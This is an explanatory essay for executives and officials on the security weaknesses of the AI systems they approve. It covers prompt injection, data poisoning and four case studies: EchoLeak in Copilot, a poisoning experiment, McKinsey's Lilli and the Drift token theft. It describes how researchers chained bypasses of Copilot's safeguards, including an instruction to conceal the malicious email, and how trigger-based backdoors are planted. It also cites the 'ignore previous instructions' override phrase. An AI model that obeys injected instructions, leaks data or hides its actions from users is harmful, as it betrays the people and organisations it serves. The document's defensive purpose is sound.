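# Do leaders understand the security weaknesses of the AI systems they commission?

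## Who commissions AI systems and how such systems can be attacked

Companies and public bodies now buy AI systems much as they buy other software. Most recent systems contain a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text so that it can continue any text it receives. A growing number can also act, for example by sending mail, changing records or making bookings. A weakness is a flaw in a system, or in something it connects to, that an attacker can use. AI systems have all the weaknesses of ordinary software and some that ordinary software lacks. The leaders who approve these systems are the directors, chief executives, ministers and agency heads with authority to fund or stop them, and they are seldom engineers. Specialists disagree about how well these leaders understand the additional weaknesses, and about whether better understanding would make the systems any safer.

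### One purchase, from approval to use

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer gets more customer email than its staff can answer. Its head of customer service has watched a supplier demonstrate an assistant that reads each incoming message, looks up the sender's record and writes a reply. For simple requests, such as a change of address, the assistant also updates the record and sends the reply without anyone checking. This makes it an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through other software.

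The head of customer service is the assistant's "business owner", the person who decides what it is for. She also decides whether it can send replies or only draft them, and whether it can change a postal address or a bank account number. These choices look purely commercial, but they determine much of the assistant's security. The chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for the insurer's security, decides what tests the assistant must pass and which permissions it should have, but in many companies can only advise against a purchase, not forbid it. Disagreements between the two therefore go to the chief executive, who decides whether the project goes ahead, how quickly, and who answers for the remaining risk. The board will probably never vote on the assistant itself, but it sets general rules on how much risk the insurer will carry, whether AI agents may touch customer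 data, and what evidence the executives must bring back. The supplier made many decisions before the insurer became a customer. Its engineers picked a model (very likely another company's), wrote the standing instructions that go in front of every customer's email, chose components from other firms, and kept some remote access for themselves.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls the supplier a "developer" and the insurer a "system operator". The insurer is also a "data custodian" because it controls the customer data. Under the code, anyone deciding whether to create a system should assess its security risks alongside the business need. The operator should check the supplier, give the assistant only the permissions its function requires, and test it before deployment, preferably with independent testers. The developer has to tell the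 operator about any threat it cannot resolve. These duties fall on organisations, so the insurer has to decide who does the checking and who reads the developer's warnings. The board, the chief executive and the CISO could easily each assume that one of the others has done these tasks.

Approval also happens more than once. Three months after launch the assistant is working well, and the head of customer service asks the supplier to let it issue small refunds. Nobody takes this back to the board, because it is a change to a setting rather than a purchase. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start.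 Other agents come to rely on it. Later an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access.

Shadow AI refers to AI tools that people use at work without the organisation's approval. For example, an employee might paste a customer's complaint into a free chatbot to get a summary. No leader commissioned the chatbot or set its limits, and it is unlikely to appear in the inventory of assets that the UK government asks operators to keep.

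In government, different people do this work. A minister decides, for instance, that a benefits office should answer letters faster, and has to defend the result in public, often without having seen a technical document about the system. The head of the department or agency, who accounts for the money and can halt the project, is the closest equivalent to a chief executive. A senior official who runs the programme fills the business owner's role, and departments have their own CISOs. The board has no exact equivalent, but finance ministries, central digital offices and public auditors each do part of its job. US federal agencies also have a role that many companies lack, an "authorizing official" who must formally accept a system's risk before it goes into operation.

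### What an attacker can reach

An attacker who wants something from the insurer, such as customer files or a diverted claims payment, has several ways to get it, only some of which have much to do with AI.

An attacker can target the model itself. Anyone who can change its parameters, the numbers set during training, can change its behaviour. Suppliers often build on other people's models, so an attacker can also publish a model with hidden behaviour built in and wait for somebody to adopt it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research in which such behaviour survived further training by the buyer, and even additional safety training.

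Attackers can also act less directly through data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Developers scrape much of their data from the public web, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on a published list of sources and replace their content. Poisoning a fairly small share of the data can be enough. Still, the attacker needs some control over training, and NIST considers such attacks difficult to mount in the real world, though Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. The insurer's more immediate worry is its own mailbox, because if the supplier retrains the assistant on old correspondence, everyone who ever wrote in will have contributed to the training data.

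An attacker can more easily influence the text that the assistant reads, because anyone with an email account can supply some. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in an email, document or web page that the model will process for someone else, and a human reader may see nothing odd. NIST lists examples that researchers have demonstrated or theorized. In one, an email makes a model inside a mail program forward messages to the attacker. In another, an email makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the contact list, like a computer worm.

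How much an attacker gains depends on the tools the assistant can use. If it can only draft replies, a successful injection produces a strange draft, but if it can send mail and edit records, the same email can leak a file or redirect a payment. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again identified this combination of autonomy, tool access and privileges as an opening for prompt injection and data compromise.

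The remaining ways in are the supplier's access and the ordinary software around the model, such as the login system, the customer database, or a scheduling plug-in from a firm unknown to the insurer. The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario very close to the insurer's. An organisation sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts, adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on old permission checks, the attacker can use account functions that should need fresh approval each time, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker doesn't have to trick the model with a cleverly worded email, and could do about as well with a stolen supplier password.

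Organisations look for such routes through adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which authorised testers try to attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated version, which the company uses to discover attacks on the agent in its web browser. A test that finds no weaknesses gives leaders only limited assurance. NIST warns that evaluations can miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. Evaluations also measure a system at only one moment.

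### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Experience with ordinary software can be bad preparation for dealing with prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because they mistake it for SQL injection, which they already know.

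Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a field on a web form, such as the surname box. A carelessly written site pastes the entry into its own command, and the database runs the attacker's SQL along with the site's. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats the entry as a surname even if it contains SQL.

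A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. When a customer's email arrives, the assistant's software combines the supplier's standing instructions, the email and the customer's record into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. It processes the supplier's "Never disclose another customer's details" and an email's "send me the file on this policyholder" with the same arithmetic. Training can make the model more likely to follow the supplier's instruction but can't guarantee it, and an attacker can keep rewording the email until the instruction fails.

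Suppliers sell remedies, and some of them help. A filter can block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but attackers can reword them in endless ways. Developers can also mark off the customer's text with labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

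Prompt injection may never be fully fixed. NIST describes the flaw as similar to the one behind SQL injection, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it might suggest that a cure will be found. He seems to be right about remedies. Both flaws come from mixing data with instructions, but databases had a distinction between the two that could be enforced, and current models do not. He writes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible. The proof concerns designs that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space without enforced separation, so it does not rule out a fix through a different design. Whether such a design is possible is unclear; *Agent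 Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to promise a fix, wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Leaders who approve an assistant today should assume that no patch will remove the risk.

The insurer can limit the damage. David C recommends designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct use of every tool the model can call, and setting limits in ordinary software that hold whatever the model produces. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can email the insurer, so an assistant reading an email should be able to do only what a stranger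 may do, which is almost nothing. But the insurer wanted the assistant because it would update records unattended. The insurer could have a person approve each change, or have separate software verify the customer and confine the assistant to that customer's record. Either option adds expense or delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give stricter advice, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and updating a customer database is hardly such a task. If the insurer cannot tolerate the remaining risk, then on David C's view this may be a bad use for a language model. The CISO can set out that choice but can't easily make it alone, since it may remove the feature the head of customer service wanted to buy.

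### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The attacks described so far target an AI system that the organisation runs. Leaders also hear a great deal about AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI, whether or not the victim does.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration of a weakness in an AI system. The testers' automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. An agent assigned to write an out-of-office reply came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. In AI-enabled attacks, by contrast, criminals build AI models into their own operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). They could use these against a firm that has never bought an AI product.

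Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems can occur together (OpenAI's attacker was itself an AI system), but they call for different decisions. An insurer worried about AI-written fraud might train its staff to check unusual payment requests, but that training would not change what its own AI assistant is permitted to do. A director who says in a survey that AI is a serious cyber risk may mean either kind of attack.

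### Recognition, understanding and action

If the insurer's chief executive says she is aware of the security risks of AI, she may mean only that she has heard of prompt injection. Being able to name a risk is recognition. Understanding means that she can explain how the risk arises and what limits it, and action means that she has changed a decision because of it.

One could test whether she recognises the risk by asking, "What attack would work on this assistant but wouldn't have worked on our old mail system?" Hidden instructions in a customer's email would be a good answer, but deepfake phone calls would be a wrong one because they don't need the assistant.

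One test of a leader's understanding might be to ask, "If an email told the assistant to send out another customer's file, what would stop it?" A leader who replies that the assistant can open only the sender's own record understands the main point, even without knowing what a token is, while one who replies that the supplier has a filter has missed it. Official guidance sets about the same standard. NCSC's *AI and cyber security* (2024), written for managers and board members without a technical background, says they need not be technical experts but should know enough to discuss the risks with key staff. Similarly, the law firm Slaughter and May cites guidance to the UK Corporate Governance Code that directors need sufficient understanding to support "constructive challenge".

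The question about action is blunter: "What did you refuse, change or pay for because of this?" The answer should point to evidence of a decision, such as a permission that the insurer withdrew or a launch that it postponed. The NCSC guidance asks more softly whether security factors into decisions about using machine-learning products, and a leader can say yes without having any particular decision in mind. NCSC's *‘Cyber security 101’ for board members* asks in a single question whether members can name the top threats and outline the measures against them, so a plain yes would not show whether they could also outline the measures.

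The levels do not always come in order. One chief executive may cut the assistant's permissions because her CISO told her to, without knowing why. Another may fully understand the risk, decide that the savings are worth it, and approve the original plan. The second has not acted by the definition above, because she changed nothing, but her decision is better informed. An unchanged plan is therefore poor evidence of ignorance unless there is also a record of the reasons she gave at the time.

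## Four attacks on AI systems, traced to the decisions behind them

Researchers and companies have published enough about four recent attacks on AI systems to link each to a decision that someone in authority made or could have made. Thieves carried out one, security researchers demonstrated two on products in daily use, and the fourth was a laboratory experiment. Two of the attacks depend on how language models work. The other two used a database flaw and stolen credentials, and AI mattered mainly because of what the product stored or could access.

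### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office programs that drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions about an organisation's files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack of that name. A company buys Copilot to answer employees' questions about company business, so Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can read. When she asks a question, Copilot searches her mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model works from. Some of those passages may come from an email a stranger sent her.

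In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one such email could make Copilot send internal data out of the company. The attacker needed no account there, and the victim did not have to click on anything. The attack worked when the victim later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

The researchers got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, so they worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but only links in the usual format, and they used a different one. The victim would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made Copilot include an image, which programs fetch automatically. The image's web address contained the stolen data, and requesting the image would send that data to whoever ran the site. Copilot's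 interface loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages, and the researchers routed the request through it. They had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have seen a broken image at most.

No customer is known to have lost data this way, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes Microsoft's assurance that nobody had exploited the flaw. The article gives its severity score as 9.3, which counts as critical. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install, but they also had no way of knowing about this particular flaw during the roughly four months Microsoft spent working on it.

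They could have known about the type of flaw. Willison (2025), writing on the day of the disclosure, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, so Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they describe prompt injection before EchoLeak as largely theoretical. Willison says such theft becomes possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can supply, and a way to send data out. A leader can check a proposed assistant for these conditions without knowing how an attacker would word the email.

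The most important decision was Microsoft's choice to sell a product that mixed outsiders' email with internal files in the same prompt. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* likewise blames the default settings. Reddy and Gujral think strictly separating the two kinds of text could have blocked the attack. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts, though doing so makes the assistant less useful.

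A customer's chief executive had a smaller decision to make, about how much Copilot could read at launch. Many companies let employees open far more files than they need, which causes little concern until a program can search all of them in seconds. Requiring the CISO to tighten those permissions before launch would not have stopped the email, but the email would have exposed less data. It would also have delayed a popular product by some months because of a flaw that nobody had yet demonstrated in it.

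### Why another email may get through

Microsoft blocked the attack that Aim Security found, but language models still cannot reliably tell instructions from data. For that reason, David C of the NCSC doubted in December 2025 that prompt injection would ever be prevented as completely as SQL injection can be.

He instead proposes a comparison with what programmers call a confused deputy, a program that holds privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. EchoLeak fits the description well because the attacker could not open the company's files, but Copilot could. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, for example by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot reliably make that check.

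He addresses part of this to risk owners as well as programmers, and he tells buyers to beware of any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time many websites relied on databases and few of those sites had protection. Breaches continued for about a decade before better defaults made the flaw rare. He fears a similar wave now that companies are building generative AI into most of their applications. If he is right about the remedy, this wave could be harder to end, because nobody has yet invented the better defaults it would require.

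He doesn't offer a count of successful attacks. For now, a supplier can only reduce the risk, which can sound like eliminating it. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempted injections. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops *n* in a row is 0.99ⁿ, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
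| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

With the 99% filter, an attacker has more than a 50% chance of getting at least one email through after 69 attempts. A filter that let through a tenth as many would raise that number to 693. Sending either number of emails costs almost nothing.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, and real attempts only roughly fit that. If an attacker sends the same email 100 times to a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text, the chance of success stays at 1%. Attackers who learn from each failure will succeed more often than the table shows. David C thinks they will probably have to refine their attempts in this way, and he recommends logging failed requests so that the organisation can catch them while they are still practising. Logging helps less with a commercial product,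 because attackers can buy their own copy and practise outside the victim's logs. The 99% is also doubtful, because a supplier can measure it only on attacks that somebody has already thought of. For any particular system, the true figure could therefore be well above or below 63%.

A message that got past Copilot's classifier still had to get past other safeguards before it could be used to steal data. Four layers that each stopped 90% of attempts would together let through one in 10,000, but that figure also assumes that the layers fail independently. Aim Security's researchers worked on each safeguard separately until they had a way round it, then chained the bypasses into a working attack.

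### Poisoned documents in a training set

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment on data poisoning. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models in order to corrupt them. No organisation had commissioned the models, and they weren't connected to anything an attacker might want.

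The team wanted to know whether an enormous training set protects a model by diluting whatever an attacker puts into it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, that would have been roughly 155,000 documents of the length the team used. If an attack's success depends on that share, poisoning becomes less practical as models grow.

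The team trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones correspondingly more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each contained an excerpt from a normal document, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The team hoped that a model trained on these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared in its prompt, and then produce gibberish.

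The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each successive token is. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the dilution.

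They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. They trained a model from Meta's Llama family to refuse harmful requests unless the requests came with a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests, so a buyer who ran those tests would have noticed nothing wrong.

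The experiment established less than headlines about 250 documents can suggest. Its main effect was gibberish, which is a nuisance and easy to notice. The team did not test whether the behaviour would survive the further training that companies give a model before they sell it, and they write that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In one of their smaller experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. It is unknown whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent leaking files in certain circumstances, would need more documents, or whether the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Attackers would also have to get their documents into the training set, which may be feasible for text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

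The experiment caused no losses, and no one has a complete fix yet. The researchers recommend work on filtering data before training and on detecting hidden behaviour afterwards. A leader who buys a finished model has little influence over either and can only ask the supplier how it handles them.

She has much more say when her own organisation supplies the training data. The home insurer in the earlier example might let its supplier retrain the email assistant on several hundred thousand old messages. The size of the archive would offer little protection, because an outsider could send the insurer a few hundred emails over a year or two. The head of customer service could decide to train only on replies the insurer's staff had written, and the CISO could insist on a record of where each item came from, so that the supplier could remove suspect items and retrain. Both measures take little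 work before training, but much more once the assistant is in use.

### An old flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built the AI platform Lilli for its staff, who use it to question a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the firm launched Lilli in 2023, and more than 70% of its staff of over 43,000 now use it. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing, and its account of the break-in also advertises its business.

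Lilli's database held users' conversations, details of their documents, and the standing instructions that govern how the model answers and what it refuses to do.

On 28 February 2026 CodeWall set its AI agent to attack Lilli without a password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli accepts requests from other software. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. Lilli's programmers had used parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection, for the content of each search but not for the field names, which the program inserted directly into its database command. The agent placed SQL in the field names and used the error messages to adjust each new request. After fifteen rounds it began to receive live data.

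CodeWall claims that the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. The company's founder told The Stack that the attempt cost $20 in tokens. This was an AI-enabled attack on an AI product, but a patient human could have used the same flaw, and neither would have needed to fool Lilli's language model.

CodeWall lists the data it could reach, including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey replied on 11 March in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). It confirmed a vulnerability, which it said it had fixed within hours. It said its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

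The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall writes that it looked only at what it needed to prove the flaw, and one can count 46.5 million messages without reading them. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had reached only the names of the files, and that the firm stored the files themselves elsewhere. McKinsey's reply covers client data but does not address employees' own conversations or whether an intruder could have changed anything. The existence of a serious flaw is therefore well established, but the figures for its extent depend on CodeWall's own account.

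CodeWall's most worrying claim is that an intruder who could write to the database could have replaced Lilli's instructions with a single command, for instance to make Lilli give consultants slightly wrong financial models or slip confidential material into its answers. CodeWall does not claim to have tried this. Digital Health Insights reports that Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, regarded the case as a conventional security failure that reached unusually far because Lilli kept its prompts, reference material, settings and user histories in one place. That seems a fair description. The same flaw would have exposed records in an ordinary database, but in Lilli's it may also have let an intruder alter the advice that tens of thousands of people received.

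CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. By the next day, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, withdrawn the public documentation and taken a development environment offline. According to CodeWall, Lilli had been running for more than two years and McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing, and a widely used testing tool had also missed the flaw.

No one could have expected the chief executive to notice an unprotected field name, but she could have paid outside testers to attack the whole product before launch and again as it grew, and asked them to do more than run the usual scanners. She could also have asked who could change the assistant's instructions, and who would notice if they did. These questions apply to any important application, but excitement about an AI product makes it easy to ask only about the AI.

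In June 2025 two researchers got into McHire, the chatbot platform that McDonald's uses in hiring, with the password "123456" on a test account that nobody had used since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025). Through it they could reach the records of 64 million job applications. A supplier, Paradox.ai, had built the system, but Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* notes that the buyer and the supplier are typically both responsible for checking default passwords. When two parties share that responsibility and no named person is in charge, an account can easily be forgotten for years.

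### The keys that customers gave to Drift

Drift is a chatbot for company websites. It talks to visitors and turns promising conversations into entries in Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The sales-software firm Salesloft acquired Drift in 2024, according to The Record.

Drift needs access to its customers' systems, which they grant by issuing an access token, a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password. Anyone who copies the string can generally use it too. Customers could connect Drift to much more than Salesforce, and Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services for which the thieves obtained tokens. A head of sales who approved a website chatbot had therefore also given an outside company access to the customer database, and perhaps to some employees' email.

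Between March and June 2025 intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, and explored the company's systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens, without having to send the chatbot a malicious message. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export data from one Salesforce customer after another, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Larsen, Lin and colleagues, who work for Google, believe that the intruders mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys that would open further systems.

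A Google analyst put the number of "potentially impacted organizations" at over 700, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed their involvement, more than 20 of which sell security products.

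Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known thefts. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the product but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Google published a warning on 26 August and extended it two days later to every service connected to Drift. Salesloft has since maintained that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reports. That may be true of the chatbot's code, but the customers lost their data because they had given Drift access to it.

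The same thieves targeted two security companies, Okta and Zscaler, over the same days. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from a list of approved network addresses, so Salesforce blocked the thieves when they tried to use Okta's token from another address. Zscaler had no such restriction, and the thieves took customers' names, business email addresses and phone numbers, along with the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it.

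The comparison involves only two companies, and much of the information about Okta comes from Okta itself, which sells products for controlling access. Its security chief also said that the thieves had not been persistent and had probably run one script against everyone, so a more determined attacker might have found another way in. Still, the comparison is unusually direct evidence that one measure, adopted in advance, decided the outcome.

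*The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) describes a "significant effort" to set up the restrictions, which included moving all employees onto a private network so that their connections would come from known addresses. Many software suppliers do not offer such restrictions. A CISO can propose a project like this but needs an executive to fund it and to tolerate the inconvenience. Zscaler's loss depended on a simpler decision about how long a supplier should keep its access after a customer stops using its product.

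Both companies employ people who understand tokens very well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Zscaler's CISO told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others. A questionnaire may record how a supplier says it protects its customers' keys, but it doesn't limit what a thief can do with them. Later in 2025 attackers struck again through another supplier, Gainsight. Okta explains in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that it requires its suppliers to support central login and the automated removal of access, but admits that some still do not.

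### What a leader would have had to grasp

A leader could understand all four attacks without being able to carry out any of them. The answers in the right-hand column sound informed but don't show that understanding.

| Attack | What a leader has to grasp | Answers that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Email to Copilot | Anyone who can email an employee may be able to give instructions to her assistant, which then works with her access. A filter lowers the odds of each attempt. The possible loss depends on what the assistant can read and where it can send data. | "Our staff know not to click on links." "The supplier's filter stops 99%." |
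| Poisoned training data | A few hundred documents may be enough, however large the collection, and ordinary tests can miss behaviour that needs a trigger. The main protection is control over who contributes. The evidence so far comes from experiments. | "We have too much data for a few bad files to matter." "Hackers can now take over any model." |
| Break-in at Lilli | An AI product is also a web application with a database. Someone who breaks into the database may be able to change the assistant's instructions as well as read its records. | "The model refuses harmful requests." |
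| Tokens stolen from Drift | Connecting a product gives its supplier a key to the organisation's own systems. The key may work for anyone who steals it until somebody cancels or restricts it. | "The supplier passed our questionnaire." "We stopped using that product." |

Exaggerating the risks is a failure, just as complacency is. A minister who believes that 250 web pages can turn any chatbot against its users may cancel a useful project, or may spend money inspecting a supplier's training data when restricting access tokens would do more good.

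The standard also depends on the system. A director whose company has never trained a model doesn't need the second row yet, but almost everyone who approves an AI product connected to other systems needs the last. A good reply about Drift might be, "They can get into our customer records, but only from their own servers, and we cancel that access on the day the contract ends," which her CISO could then check.

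## The case for showing leaders how their AI systems can be attacked

Before chatbots were in common use, two American researchers wrote primers for policymakers on attacks against AI. Marcus Comiter wrote *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2019. Lohn (2020) covered much of the same ground in *Hacking AI*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both thought that the people who approve AI systems must understand how attackers can make them fail, because engineers could not promise to remove the flaws. Their argument is still the best starting point for showing leaders an attack before they approve a system.

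### Two primers for policymakers

Comiter illustrates the problem using a program that recognises stop signs. It learns patterns of pixels from thousands of photographs, and those patterns work for variations the photographs contain, such as shade or an odd angle. An attacker can add a variation they don't contain, such as a few pieces of tape, and the program may classify the sign as a green light. He compares this to the inflatable tanks the Allies used in 1944 to convince German reconnaissance that they would invade at Calais. The Germans were matching shapes and markings in aerial photographs, so painted balloons were good enough. Comiter calls tricks like the tape "input attacks" and treats data poisoning as the other main danger. He thinks no patch can remove either, because both exploit the way the programs learn.

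He therefore wants organisations to run a "suitability test" before they deploy an AI system. They would ask what the system is worth, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what they would lose by not having the system, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The result can be full use, limited use under human supervision, or no use at all.

Comiter's examples, which a leader could follow without any mathematics, show that a system can be easy to attack and still be worth using. A military system that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures may be a poor use of AI, because the enemy owns the aircraft and can build a similar dataset to practise on, however well the original is guarded. A social network's filter for extremist posts is also easy to attack, but it is an acceptable use of AI. At worst, an attacker can make the filter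 useless, which leaves the network no worse off than it would be without one, and human moderators could not read everything anyway.

Lohn carried out an attack for his readers. He gave a common image-recognition program a photograph of Healy Hall, a well-known building at Georgetown, and the program labeled it a castle with 85.8% confidence. This was a reasonable label, since the program had no category for universities. Lohn then used published techniques to change many of the pixels very slightly. People could see no difference, but the program now labeled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Having an exact copy of the program made it easier. Without one, Lohn writes, he could probably still have produced a wrong answer, but it would have been harder to get a triceratops.

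Lohn is pessimistic about defences that try to make the model itself resistant, which he compares to a game of Whack-a-Mole, and more hopeful about defences in the system around it. Comiter opens with a terrorist who paralyses a city's traffic with $1.50 worth of tape. Lohn points out that a car that misreads a stop sign may still stop, because its laser detects crossing traffic or because it knows that such junctions usually have signs. How much the flaw matters depends on the rest of the car, and somebody has to decide to pay for those safeguards. Lohn doesn't want to ban machine learning. He thinks policymakers have to weigh each case, since few people would bother to attack a film recommender, while a weapons system has determined enemies. In every case, he concludes, "the management of risk must be informed by technical understanding". Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, a later primer, also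 considers it crucial for policymakers to understand malicious attacks on AI.

Comiter and Lohn were right that some flaws would remain after patching and that an attacker might not need to break in. Microsoft fixed the route by which an email could make Copilot leak files, but nobody has fixed prompt injection. Sending that email required only the recipient's address. Lohn also wrote that changing a single data point can sometimes be enough to damage a model. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents was confined to a laboratory, but it suggests that a small amount of bad data can damage much larger models too. But prompt injection has a different cause from the one Comiter and Lohn described, since their examples mostly depend on brittle patterns in images.

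They were less successful at predicting which attacks leaders would face. None of the attacks on Copilot, Lilli or Drift used a doctored image. The attack on Lilli relied on an old database flaw, and the one on Drift relied on stolen access tokens. Comiter thought that existing cybersecurity tools could not solve the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies came close to the opposite view in 2026, when they advised organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks and add AI-specific measures there. Okta's experience supports the agencies' view, because it kept the Drift thieves out with a list of approved network addresses.

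Christo Wilson, a computer scientist, called Comiter's primer "pretty decent" in Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), but objected to its main term, "AI attack", because security researchers say "adversarial learning". Today a director could also easily take "AI attack" to mean an attack that uses AI rather than an attack on an AI system.

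### The argument, step by step

For an organisation that is about to buy an AI system, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders decide what the system may reach, when it launches and how much to spend on it.
2. Some weaknesses cannot be removed, and only decisions of that sort can limit them.
3. A leader who doesn't know this accepts a risk unawares.
4. A concrete attack will teach her about the risk better than a risk score will.

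If all this is true, the organisation should show her an attack before she approves the system.

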